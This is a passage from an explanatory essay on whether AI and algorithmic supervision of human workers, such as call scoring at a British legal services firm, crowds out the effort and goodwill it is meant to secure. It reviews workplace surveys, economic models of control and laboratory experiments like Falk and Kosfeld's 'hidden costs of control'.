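# Does AI supervision of human workers crowd out the conduct it is meant to secure?

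## What is AI supervision, and what is it meant to secure?

AI supervision is the use of artificial intelligence, or of simpler algorithms, to set requirements for human workers, watch them, judge their work, or reward and penalize them. Employers use it, as they have always used human supervisors, because they want effort, careful work, honesty and cooperation, and doubt that workers will provide enough of these unprompted. Psychologists and economists have spent decades testing whether supervision weakens the motives that would have produced the same conduct without it. If it weakens them enough, employers get less of that conduct than they would have without supervision.

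Co-op Legal Services, part of the British supermarket and funeral group, advises people by telephone on wills and probate, the legal settling of a dead person's estate. It now scores those calls with an OpenAI system that assesses more than 50 points in each one, according to Rose's *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (2026). Managers receive pass and fail marks, which they use to analyse staff performance. An anonymous employee told the Guardian that the system created a sense of distrust and differed from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". The firm answered that AI lets it review every conversation, keep standards consistent and coach staff better, and that it had received no formal complaints. Both accounts are limited evidence, because the complaint comes from one person and the system had reached a few dozen staff only a couple of months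 earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

Suppose one of these call handlers answers a call from a man whose wife died last week. Her employer wants effort, which means answering promptly and staying attentive throughout, and quality, which means giving correct advice kindly. It presumably also wants honesty, so that she tells the man if he could settle a small estate himself without paying for the service. And it wants her to help others, for example by spending ten minutes after the call showing a new colleague how to fill in a form. A score built from recordings can measure much of the effort and quality. Honesty is harder to measure, particularly because the Co-op's system, according to Bot Mutiny, is used partly to find ways of raising sales. The help she gives her colleague happens off the phone,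 so it does not count towards the score. It is unmeasured conduct, meaning work that matters to the employer but that the supervisor does not record or reward.

Economists call the party who wants the work done the principal and the party who does it the agent, which here means the human worker, not the software. Control is any restriction or check the principal places on the agent, such as a minimum number of calls, an audit or continuous recording. Intrinsic motivation is willingness to do a task well without external reward or threat. It can come from interest in the work, commitment to its purpose or regard for the employer. For example, a handler may like sorting out complicated estates, or may think a widower deserves a straight answer.

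### The four jobs of a supervisor

A human supervisor in a call centre tells people what to do, watches them do it, judges how well they did it, and decides the consequences. AI can take over any of these tasks without the others. At the Co-op, software does the watching and most of the judging, while managers decide what follows from a bad score. Elsewhere the score affects pay. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. It found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that rates the sentiment of the call. Union representatives told the researchers that these ratings can affect the variable part of pay by up to 40%.

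The distinction between these jobs matters when interpreting the evidence, because experimenters usually automate only one at a time. An experiment in which an algorithm sets a minimum output tests requirement-setting. An experiment in which people write an essay for an AI grader tests judging, and its result may not hold for an algorithm that only counts keystrokes.

A related distinction is between recording work and making decisions about it. Researchers have studied electronic performance monitoring, the recording and analysis of work behaviour by technical means, since the 1980s, and for most of that time a human manager read the output. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the same distinction. It defines digital monitoring as collecting and processing information about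 workers in order to influence or manage them, and algorithmic management as using programmed procedures, with or without AI, to coordinate their labour. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) argue that treating monitoring as part of algorithmic management hides a source of strain on workers, which is a good reason to ask of any deployment whether people object to being recorded or to the decisions that follow.

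EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, concluded that most current tools assist human managers and do not fully automate their decisions. It is less clear how much the managers add. Pannini and Benassi found that many managers in the British call centres had only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked. Call handlers could get a manager to review a bad score in some workplaces but hardly could in others. When a manager simply passes the score on, the worker is in nearly the same position as someone judged by the software alone.

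### How common is each job?

The best employer data come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. These totals count even a plain rota program, which need not use AI, so the figures for single tools are more informative. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) gives several of these, which the table sorts by supervisory task. The top row shows the OECD's own figure for instruction.

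| Job | Tool | US firms | Firms in four European countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Any tool that instructs workers | 90% | 69% |
| Watching | Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Watching | Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Judging | Performance leaderboard visible to other staff | about 50% | 7% |
| Rewarding | Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
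| Sanctioning | Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |

European firms let software assign work but mostly leave rewards and punishments to managers, while American firms use software in every area of supervision. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the difference to regulation. The list has no separate entry for judging, and the leaderboard comes closest.

Ipsos did the fieldwork for that survey between June and August 2024, which is a long time ago for this technology. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a newer Eurobarometer poll, from October 2026, of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU. In that poll, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications. The two surveys can't be compared to find a trend, because they cover different firms and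 ask different questions.

Workers report less supervision than managers do. In the Joint Research Centre's survey of all EU member states, 37% of workers said that a digital system monitors their hours and 14% that cameras monitor their activities. Algorithms allocate shifts to 24% and tasks to 21%. For 9%, as for the call handler, software both tracks their activity on digital tools and evaluates them. *A new world of work*, from the EU agency Eurofound, reports a similar result from the agency's European Working Conditions Survey, in which 17% of workers said that a computer program monitors their performance to at least some extent.

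Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) brings together several surveys from the United States. In a 2024 survey of 1,273 workers, 37% reported regular monitoring of their productivity, 34% reported automated schedules and 32% reported automated task assignment. In a survey of 18,429 people in early 2025, 12% of employees said their employer used technology to monitor their performance "a lot", and about 42% reported at least a little. Another 17% were not sure.

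That 42% is far below the 90% of American managers who report some monitoring tool, but the two figures can both be accurate. A manager answers for the whole firm and a worker for herself, the OECD left out workplaces with fewer than 20 people, and some workers don't know what their employer records. The worker surveys are probably the better guide to how many people work under close electronic supervision, and they suggest that a substantial minority do. The share is far higher among people who do remote professional work through online platforms. In a European survey, three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). None of these surveys separates AI from other software, so nobody can yet say how many workers are evaluated by AI.

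Some monitoring has little to do with effort or quality. Breese reported in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (2026) that internal documents suggest Amazon gathers hundreds of data points for an AI model of union risk in its British warehouses. The economic argument for supervision does not cover this use.

### The economic case for supervision

The argument does cover a real problem. Effort is a burden to the worker and benefits the employer, who mostly cannot see it. If pay is the same regardless of effort, a worker who cares only about her own gain will ease off, and the colleagues who don't will do her share of the work.

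Suppose that skimping on a call saves a handler effort worth *c* to her, that her employer detects a skimped call with probability *p*, and that detection costs her *L*, in lost bonus or damaged prospects. She does the call properly when

*p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that skimping on a call is worth £1 to the worker and that she loses £20 of bonus if she is caught. The employer must then catch at least 5% of skimped calls to deter her. If a manager listens to two calls in a hundred and never misses a lapse, her expected loss from skimping is 40p, so she skimps. If software checks every call and catches only 60% of lapses, her expected loss is £12, so she stops. The employer could then cut the penalty to £2 and still deter her, since her expected loss would be £1.20. The best argument for cheap observation may be that an employer who sees most of what happens can deter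 lapses with milder penalties than one who sees little.

The argument for AI supervision includes benefits beyond deterrence. A manager who hears three of a handler's calls a month may happen to hear her on her worst day, whereas a score from all her calls averages that day out. Conscientious workers can also gain, because a manager can tell them from the others. Supervision also helps clients who cannot judge the service themselves. A bereaved man often cannot tell good probate advice from bad, and a mistake may surface only months later, if at all.

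Errors weaken the case without overturning it. If the software also fails a share *f* of properly handled calls, working well no longer guarantees safety, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*) × *L* ≥ *c*.

With *f* at 20%, the £2 penalty no longer deters the handler because the expected difference is only £0.80, though a £3 penalty would. As *f* approaches *p*, the score stops depending on the handler's conduct and the incentive disappears. Some of the call-centre workers Pannini and Benassi studied reported unexplained drops in their scores, and unclear criteria left them unsure how to put things right. Supervision of that kind has the drawbacks of control but does little to discipline conduct.

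Economists would call the improvement that comes from raising *p* or *L* the disciplining effect: better conduct because shirking or cheating has become costlier. The calculation so far has assumed that the handler has no other reason to do the call well. Most people have some. Write *v* for the value she places on doing it properly for its own sake, and the condition is

*v* + *p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

A handler whose *v* exceeds *c* does not need supervision. The standard argument still holds in her case if recording her leaves *v* unchanged, since the supervision would only be wasted. Crowding out occurs when *v* falls because control or incentives weaken intrinsic motivation or trust. Net backfire is the narrower case in which crowding out exceeds the disciplining effect of supervision, so the targeted conduct gets worse.

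People often confuse crowding out with net backfire. A handler's calls might earn 70 out of 100 without supervision. If scoring adds 15 points through discipline but removes 5 by reducing her goodwill, her manager sees a rise to 80 and wrongly concludes that nobody's motivation has suffered. The loss may also affect work that the score doesn't measure, such as the new colleague's form. The manager would see a fall only if the lost goodwill removed more than 15 points. A rise in measured performance therefore rules out net backfire on the thing measured, but not crowding out.

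Older research on electronic monitoring hints that it can affect workers' performance and their commitment differently. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) reviewed studies published between 1987 and 2020 and counted the direction of their results. Nine studies found a positive effect on performance, four a negative effect and seven no effect. For commitment to the organisation, one found a positive effect, nine a negative effect and four no effect. These counts ignore the size of the effects and the quality of the studies, and the two sets of results come almost entirely from different workplaces, so they cannot show that the same people worked harder and cared less. Commitment is also not quite the same as intrinsic motivation, on which the review found only six studies, three positive, two negative and one null. Only one study appears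 in all three counts, and it found higher performance but lower motivation and commitment.

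## How can supervision reduce the conduct it targets?

Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations for why scoring a handler's calls might lower *v*, the value she places on doing them properly. The explanations differ on which workers will react, how long the reaction will last and whether it matters that software does the supervising.

### Lost autonomy

The oldest answer, from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is that people enjoy feeling competent and self-directed, and lose some of that enjoyment when somebody rewards or constrains them for doing what they would have done anyway. Something they did by choice becomes an act of compliance. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) describes Deci's best-known experiment, in which college students worked on an interesting puzzle, some for pay and some for nothing. In a later free period,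 when nobody was paid, those who had worked for nothing played with the puzzle significantly more than those who had been paid, and reported more interest in it.

This explanation does not require the worker to infer anything about the person in charge. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) points out that most of the evidence for it comes from settings where the experimenter, not another participant, introduced the reward. The paper cites an experiment in which children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After they received a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40%. A toy is unlikely to offend a child, so a lower opinion of the adult probably does not explain the drop. Close supervision and arbitrary deadlines have much the same effect as money on tasks people enjoy.

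If this account is right, the damage should be greatest in work that people like. A handler who finds complicated estates fascinating has much more to lose when her employer starts scoring calls than a colleague who finds them tedious.

### A breach of the implicit contract

In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, the economist Bruno Frey (1993) supposes that workers can have a psychological contract with their employer. Workers who have one see tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and reduce their effort. According to the abstract of a companion article from the same year, reproduced in the blog post *Noted without comment* (2009), workers have more morale than their employer gives them credit for. When the employer regulates them as if they had less, it unilaterally breaks the implicit contract, and they withdraw what Frey calls their "excess morale".

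The distrust signal is what a worker infers about her employer's opinion of workers from the decision to control them. In Frey's account, the signal causes harm because it is wrong. Someone who was already skimping has no grievance and no extra effort to withdraw, so the fall in effort should come from people who were giving more than they had to. It also seems to follow that existing staff should react more strongly than new recruits, who knew about the scoring when they took the job and had no earlier understanding for the employer to break.

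Frey also predicts that crowding out is likely to outweigh discipline where employer and worker have a personal relationship, and that the reverse is likely where the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market. A solicitor with four staff therefore has more reason to be cautious about installing call scoring than a platform whose workers never meet anyone from the company.

### Bad news about the task or the worker

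Bénabou and Tirole ask what a worker learns about the job, or about herself, from the incentives her employer chooses. In their model, the worker does not know how unpleasant a task will be, but her employer does, having watched many people attempt it. An employer who knows that the task is unpleasant worries that the worker will not bother, and so offers a bigger bonus. The worker can infer this, so she takes a big bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

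For example, suppose the task is worth 9 to her and the effort it takes, measured in the same units, is equally likely to be 4 or 12. She expects it to take 8, so she does it, with a margin of 1. Now her employer offers a bonus of 5, which she knows employers offer only for the dull version. Her return rises to 14, but the effort she expects rises to 12, so the bonus increases her margin by only 1. If the employer later withdraws it, her return drops back to 9 while she still expects the task to take 12, and she stops. Bénabou and Tirole prove the general result that rewards are weak reinforcers while they last and negative reinforcers after they end.

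The argument extends to supervision. An employer who gains most from giving able workers more freedom will watch the less able more closely, so a worker who is watched closely learns something about how able her employer thinks she is. This requires the employer to know something the worker doesn't, and to be more inclined to control her when that information is bad. Bénabou and Tirole expect the gap in knowledge to be wider in education, health and new occupations than in standardized jobs. By the same logic, a trainee should react more to close supervision than a handler with ten years' experience.

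The model only partly explains backfire, because the incentive still increases effort while it is in force, though by less than the employer hoped. The damage appears after the employer removes the incentive, or when the worker knows that nobody can catch her, because the discouraging news still affects her but the threat does not. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a teenager whose parents strictly forbid smoking and who finds it all the more tempting when they are out.

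They also identify a statistical problem that applies to all the evidence on supervision. Employers offer the strongest incentives to the people they expect to work least. Someone comparing workers may therefore find less effort under strong incentives than under weak ones, and wrongly conclude that incentives reduce effort when they increased it. A survey showing that closely monitored workers are less motivated is open to the same objection.

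### A signal that most others shirk

Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*, models three types of worker. Some are always selfish, some are always fair to their employer, and the rest are conformists, who behave fairly only if they believe that most non-conformists are fair. The employer has seen many workers and knows roughly how many are fair. Conformists don't know this, so they look to the employer's behaviour for a clue.

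In another invented example, a firm has 100 workers, 40 of them conformists. A fair worker produces 10 with or without control. A selfish one produces 6 under control and nothing without it. One employer has learned that 80% of the other 60 workers are fair. If she trusts everyone, the conformists behave fairly and the firm produces 880. If she introduces control, the conformists conclude that most people are selfish and act accordingly, and the firm produces 792. A second employer has learned that only 30% of the 60 are fair. Her firm produces 580 under trust and 672 under control. Each employer chooses the option that produces more, so workers can tell from her choice what she has learned about people like them.

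Control would reduce the first employer's output by a net 88 units. The whole loss comes from the conformists, since control would not reduce the output of any worker with fixed attitudes. The argument holds only if the number of conformists is in a middle range. With only 10, even the optimistic employer would prefer control. With 60, the pessimistic employer would do better by pretending to trust the workers, who could then no longer infer anything from an employer's trust.

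Unlike Deci and Ryan's explanation, Sliwka's applies even when no one enjoys the task. It also holds between strangers, because the signal concerns workers in general. It should matter most in large firms and newly formed departments, where people cannot see how hard others work, and much less where they can. Sliwka also shows how control could improve behaviour. If it drives away enough selfish workers, conformists may take their cue from remaining colleagues who are mostly fair.

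### Lost esteem and low expectations

People also work well because they want others to think well of them. *Pride and Prejudice* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2008) assumes that a person values esteem more from some audiences than from others. In its model, control signals that the employer is not worth impressing, so the worker loses that reason to make an effort. The paper uses the same idea to explain why unconditionally high pay and employers with a mission motivate people. The model implies that the same control should do more damage when it comes from an employer whose good opinion the worker had valued.

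Sliwka doubts that esteem can explain why a minimum requirement lowered average effort in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. The participants were anonymous, so it is hard to see whose esteem they could have been seeking. This objection is fair for the laboratory but weaker for a call centre, where the handler sees her manager every day.

Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, offer a related explanation based on guilt. In their account, a worker who hates to let people down gives exactly as much as she thinks her employer expects. If control leads her to think the employer expects little, she gives little, so control that doesn't carry this message should do no harm. They suggest that workers are more likely to accept control as legitimate when it is not aimed at one person, or when it protects something the employer already owns.

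A single worker could react for several of these reasons at once. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sorted 50 economic experiments by the mechanism that might explain the results, counting some under more than one. Bad news about the principal fitted 29% of them, and lost autonomy fitted 25%. The largest group, 49%, fitted a third mechanism, in which the incentive makes the situation feel like a market and so makes self-interest seem appropriate. In 31%, the incentive strengthened social motives, an effect called crowding in. These shares are rough, because few of the experiments were designed to separate the mechanisms and the two economists had to use their judgement in ambiguous cases. All 50 experiments involved sharing or cooperation, where people have some generosity that an incentive could reduce.

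### When does the loss exceed the gain?

Whatever the mechanism, an employer needs to know whether the loss is larger than the gain from discipline. Let *s* be the intensity of supervision, for example the share of calls an employer checks. Total conduct is

*y*(*s*) = *d*(*s*) + *m*(*s*),

where *d* is the part that workers provide because of supervision and *m* the part they provide voluntarily. In these terms crowding out is a fall in *m*, and net backfire is a total below *y*(0). The fall in *m* is what economists call the hidden costs of control: the voluntary effort that workers withdraw because their employer controls them.

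Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two ways in which *m* can fall. In categorical crowding, the mere presence of control costs something, however light it is. In marginal crowding, each further unit costs something. Suppose that voluntary conduct starts at 20, that any control at all removes 6, and that each unit of supervision adds 1 through discipline. Then without supervision *y* is 20, and with it

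*y* = 14 + *s*.

Supervision improves conduct only when *s* is above 6, and this threshold doesn't include the cost of running it. The table compares this with purely marginal crowding, in which each unit of supervision adds 1 unit of conduct through discipline and removes 0.4 units of voluntary conduct.

| Intensity *s* | Disciplined part *d* | Voluntary part, categorical | Total, categorical | Voluntary part, marginal | Total, marginal |
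|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 16 | 26 |

Both kinds of crowding reduce motivation, but in this example only categorical crowding reduces total conduct, and only when supervision is light. An employer who tries a little monitoring, sees conduct fall from 20 to 15 and gives up would be wrong to infer that heavy monitoring would lower it further. Marginal crowding can also reduce the total if it is steep enough. If each unit of supervision removed 1.5 of voluntary conduct, the total would be 20 − 0.5*s*, and every increase in supervision would lower it until no voluntary conduct remained.

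In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, the loss is proportional to the motivation a person starts with. If a committed worker whose voluntary conduct is 20 has a categorical loss (the loss from being supervised at all) of 6, or 30%, an uncommitted worker who starts at 5 would lose 1.5. If supervision also adds 4 to each worker's conduct, the committed worker falls from 20 to 18 and the uncommitted one rises from 5 to 7.5. Their average rises only from 12.5 to 12.75, so a manager who looks only at the average would conclude that supervision had done almost nothing and miss that it had changed the two workers' conduct in opposite directions.

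Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both kinds of crowding from an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, in which 192 German students could contribute to a common pot. Without a bonus, the students gave 37 units on average, while a purely selfish player would have given 25. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large one raised contributions to 53 units, hardly more than the 50 that selfish players would have given for the same bonus. By fitting a straight line through the two bonus conditions, they estimated that offering any bonus at all reduced what students gave above the selfish level by 21%. Each extra unit of bonus then raised contributions by 0.31 units, 26% less than the 0.42 expected without crowding. On these estimates, a bonus had to exceed about 8 units before it raised contributions at all.

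That calculation shows how to measure the two effects, but it is not a forecast for workplaces. It uses only two bonus levels and assumes that the response between them is linear. The students were also responding to a prize, and nobody was watching them work.

### The rival explanation: multitasking

Conduct can get worse under supervision even if nobody's motives change. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker whose tasks compete for her attention. If her employer rewards one task, time spent on the others means forgoing some of that reward, so she shifts effort towards the rewarded task. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers by pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates may produce more at lower quality,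 or wear out the machines.

The call handler may help her new colleague less even if she is as fond of the colleague as ever, and as willing to work hard. She used to lose nothing by spending ten minutes explaining a form. Now she loses a well-scored call and part of a bonus, so she explains fewer forms even though her *v* has not changed. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, for this reason, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when good objective measures of output are available. The case for rewarding a measurable task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

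Multitasking and crowding out both predict that helpfulness will decline, so a decline does not show which is responsible. A fall in the measured conduct can distinguish them, because a handler whose calls get worse on the scored qualities has not simply moved her effort towards what pays. This test works only if the score captures all of the conduct in question, since a handler scored on speed may become faster and less kind. Unmeasured acts that take no time or attention from scored work are also informative. If she stops pointing out errors in her own favour on her payslip after scoring begins, competition for her attention is an unlikely reason.

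A third test is to end the supervision. If the worker's motives haven't changed, she should go back to her old division of effort as soon as the bonus stops. If she has learned something discouraging about the job or her employer, the effect should last. Bénabou and Tirole add that multitasking cannot explain why people in the psychological experiments later *reported* less interest in the activity. The cleanest test is to keep the control and the payments identical and vary only who chose them or why. Behaviour should then differ if the theories based on signals are right, but not if multitasking is the explanation.

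### If the supervisor is a machine

These theories don't address AI supervisors, so the following predictions are deductions from them. Workers should lose about as much autonomy under software as under a manager, because the constraint itself causes the loss. They could lose more if software checks every call where a manager checked three a month. The multitasking problem should also persist, because workers put effort into the tasks that are rewarded, whether software or a manager measures them. AI would reduce the problem for any task it made newly measurable, but could draw more effort away from the tasks that remain unmeasured.

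Control should signal less about the employer's opinion of the handler if the software itself decides to impose it. She has no implicit bargain with a scoring program, and it has no opinion of her character for her to resent. She presumably doesn't want its esteem or feel guilty about letting it down. Frey's distinction between personal and abstract relationships also suggests that the disciplining effect of supervision is more likely to outweigh crowding out when the supervisor is a machine.

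However, workplaces rarely meet that condition. At Co-op Legal Services, people chose to have software score the calls. A handler who attributes the system to her employer can infer distrust from the decision to install it, just as she could from a decision to have a manager listen in. The software may frustrate her desire for esteem in a second way, because if it leads her manager to stop listening to calls, nobody whose opinion she values will hear the good ones.

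For two of the theories, a machine could even strengthen the signal. Bénabou and Tirole's argument and Sliwka's both depend on the principal knowing more than the worker, and a system that has compared thousands of handlers may have better information than any manager about a handler's ability or about how many of her colleagues skimp. Sliwka mentions software that tracks performance across a large firm's locations as one way employers gain this advantage. If such a system picked out one handler for extra checks, she would have good reason to treat that as news about herself, but she would learn nothing from checks applied to everybody by default.

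An experimenter can separate these possibilities by imposing the same requirement on all workers, but telling some that a person chose it and others that an algorithm did. Any difference in how much effort the two groups withdraw reflects what workers infer from the choice. The effort withdrawn by workers who were told an algorithm chose reflects lost autonomy and any resentment toward the people who put the algorithm in charge.

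## What do laboratory experiments on control show?

Sliwka's model and Ellingsen and Johannesson's both offer explanations for a laboratory result that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Many later experiments on control use Falk and Kosfeld's design, some with the same number of points.

### The original experiment

Falk and Kosfeld paired students anonymously for a single interaction, with one as the principal and the other as the agent. The agent started with 120 points, which were worth money, and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. The transfer stands for effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker.

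Before the agent chose, the principal could either let her give anything from 0 to 120 points or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the pair. On standard assumptions, imposing the minimum cannot hurt the principal. A selfish agent gives nothing if she is free and exactly the minimum if she is not. A fair-minded agent might give 40, which leaves both players with 80, and a minimum of 5 gives her no reason to give less.

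Many agents did give less, however. Each one stated in advance what she would give with and without the minimum, so Falk and Kosfeld could see how every individual reacted. They found similar results in a version where agents decided only after learning the principal's actual choice.

| Minimum | Agents | Mean transfer without control | Mean transfer with control | Agents who gave less under control |
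|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 64% |
| 10 | 72 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 57% |
| 20 | 67 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 42% |

With a minimum of 5, control halved the average transfer. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, used the original data to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the loss. The intervals were 8.5 to 17.4 points at a minimum of 5, 2.8 to 8.2 at a minimum of 10, and a gain of 3.1 to a loss of 5.7 at a minimum of 20. Control therefore reduced transfers on balance at the two lower minimums, while at the highest one the loss of goodwill and the gain from discipline roughly cancelled out.

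Controlled agents gave on average 7.2, 7.5 and 5.4 points more than the minimum, from the lowest minimum to the highest. They stayed fairly close to the minimum at each level, so a higher minimum did less harm largely because it guaranteed more. This would fit Schnedler and Vadovic's account, in which an agent takes control as a hint about how much the principal expects, though it doesn't rule out the other accounts.

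Most principals seem to have anticipated the problem. Only 29% imposed the minimum of 10. A clear majority also chose not to impose a minimum when the one available was 5, and about half chose not to when it was 20.

The averages combine people who reacted in opposite ways. With the minimum of 10, the 57% who gave less under control roughly halved their transfers. Another 25% gave more, and the remaining 18% gave the same amount either way, 22.3 points on average. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, separate the two forces at work with a formula that they take from Schnedler and Vadovic. Write *k* for the minimum, *n* for what an agent gives when free and *r* for what she gives under control. The change in her transfer is then

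*r* − *n* = [max(*k*, *n*) − *n*] + [*r* − max(*k*, *n*)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of raising low transfers to the minimum. The second is the agent's psychological reaction. If *k* is 10, an agent who would freely give nothing but gives 10 under control has a direct effect of +10 and no reaction. An agent who would freely give 36 but gives 19 under control has no direct effect and a reaction of −17. Negative reactions are the hidden costs of control. Falk and Kosfeld found significant hidden costs at all three minimums, including the one where control did no net harm.

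Another version of the experiment was closer to employment. The principal paid the agent a wage and decided whether to impose a minimum. Agents in such games usually repay a generous wage with more effort, but they did so less strongly when the principal also imposed a minimum. An employer who pays well and supervises closely may therefore lose some of the extra effort that good pay would have bought.

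### When someone else imposes the minimum

Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about being controlled. Those who had given less because of it mostly mentioned distrust and a lack of autonomy. Only the complaint about distrust might disappear if the supervisor were software.

In another treatment, agents had to give at least 10 points, as controlled agents did in the main experiment, but the rules of the game, not the principal, set the minimum. The negative effect of control vanished, so having fewer options was not enough on its own to reduce generosity. Since only the source of the minimum differed, the result suggests that agents in the main experiment had objected to what the principal's choice to impose it implied about the principal's opinion of them.

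Burdin and his co-authors pointed out that agents in the treatment had the minimum from the start, so they never had any freedom to lose. People who know that they might have been free could still resent a restriction, whoever imposes it. An employer therefore can't conclude from the treatment that a requirement does not reduce goodwill as long as no person seems to have chosen it.

To test this, Burdin and colleagues added a third player. At the University of Massachusetts, 38 agents played the ordinary game with a minimum of 10. Another 53 played a version in which a neutral student decided whether to impose the minimum. This student received a flat $5 and gained nothing from the transfer. The table groups the agents in each version by their reaction to control and gives each group's average transfer without control, then with it.

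| Reaction to control | Principal decides: share | Principal decides: transfers | Third party decides: share | Third party decides: transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives less | 42% | 36.2, then 18.8 | 4% | 23.5, then 20.0 |
| Gives the same | 21% | 25.1 in both cases | 42% | 27.4 in both cases |
| Gives more | 37% | 1.9, then 11.6 | 55% | 1.1, then 10.8 |
| All agents | 100% | 21.2, then 17.5 | 100% | 12.9, then 18.0 |

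Only two of the 53 agents gave less when a neutral third party controlled them. The bottom row of the table weakens this as evidence for impersonal supervision. Controlled agents gave almost the same in the two versions, 17.5 and 18.0, but free agents gave 21.2 if the principal had left them free and 12.9 if the third party had. Burdin and his co-authors conclude that agents reward a principal for trusting them more than they punish one for distrusting them.

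This changes what an employer could hope to gain by handing the decision to software. If control reduces goodwill because it insults people, a neutral controller should avoid the insult and keep the goodwill. But if goodwill is a reward for being trusted, it is lost under a neutral controller even when no control is imposed, because workers have nobody to thank for leaving them alone. In the experiment, when a third party made the decision, principals did best if it imposed the minimum, but even then they received no more than principals in the other version got by trusting their agents. The evidence is fairly thin, because different people played the two versions and the difference in what agents gave when no minimum was imposed only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.044).

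The results are also evidence against lost autonomy as the explanation, at least in this game. Agents who scored high on a psychological test of the desire for autonomy were no more likely than others to give less under control. But having to give 10 points out of 120 is only a slight restriction. Deci and Ryan's theory also concerns absorbing tasks that people might do for pleasure, and giving points away is not such a task, so the theory may still hold for work that people enjoy.

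In a company, a distant manager who imposes a rule usually stands to gain from it. In *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, De Chiara, Engl and colleagues (2022) had 197 participants in Switzerland play a game with a chief executive above two supervisors, each with one worker. Each point a worker gave earned her supervisor two points and the chief executive one. Either superior could require the worker to give at least 5 points. Workers gave 29.8 points on average when neither did, 22.4 when their supervisor did, and 24.3 when the chief executive did. The drop was therefore about a quarter smaller when the minimum came from the chief executive rather than the supervisor.

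De Chiara and his co-authors suggest several reasons for the difference. The chief executive's order applied to both workers, so neither had much reason to take it personally. The chief executive was also less clearly responsible, since the supervisor might have imposed the minimum anyway. A worker who gave less in protest would mostly have hurt a supervisor who had done nothing wrong. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

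Head offices that buy call-scoring software profit from the calls, so they are closer to this chief executive than to Burdin's third party. A worker who thinks of the software as head office's decision would therefore still have a grievance, but a smaller one than if her own manager had chosen to listen in. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* adds some support for impersonal control. It used a game with a principal, an agent and an investor, in which control limited how much the agent could repay the investor. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and agent had the same financial interests, but the costs were smaller when control took the form of impersonal rules.

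### Close and distant relationships

Other experimenters have varied whether control seems legitimate and whether it binds both parties. These factors matter mainly for designing supervision. A larger number of experimenters have tested Frey's prediction that control does more damage between people who have a personal relationship.

*Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008) came closer to real supervision than most experiments. Agents worked on an actual task that was likely to interest them, and the principal chose and paid for a probability of auditing their output. Most agents worked harder when monitored. Beyond a certain intensity, more monitoring reduced some agents' effort, but only in pairs who stayed together over repeated rounds and had talked face to face for five minutes. This did not happen among anonymous strangers whose partners kept changing. In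 both settings, the gain from discipline outweighed the loss overall.

That pattern differs from Falk and Kosfeld's, in which the lightest control did the most harm. This is probably because a minimum of 5 points guarantees only 5 points, while even a small chance of an audit gives the agent a reason to work well throughout. Workplace monitoring is like an audit in this respect.

In *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) created distance differently, by randomly inviting students either to a laboratory or to take part online from wherever they liked. A total of 440 students completed the experiment. The principal could require a minimum effort of 2 or 3, or leave the agent free to choose any level from 1 to 10. Raising effort from 1 to 3, the highest minimum, cost the agent only 3 units of money and brought the principal 28. Participants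 played ten rounds, each with a new partner.

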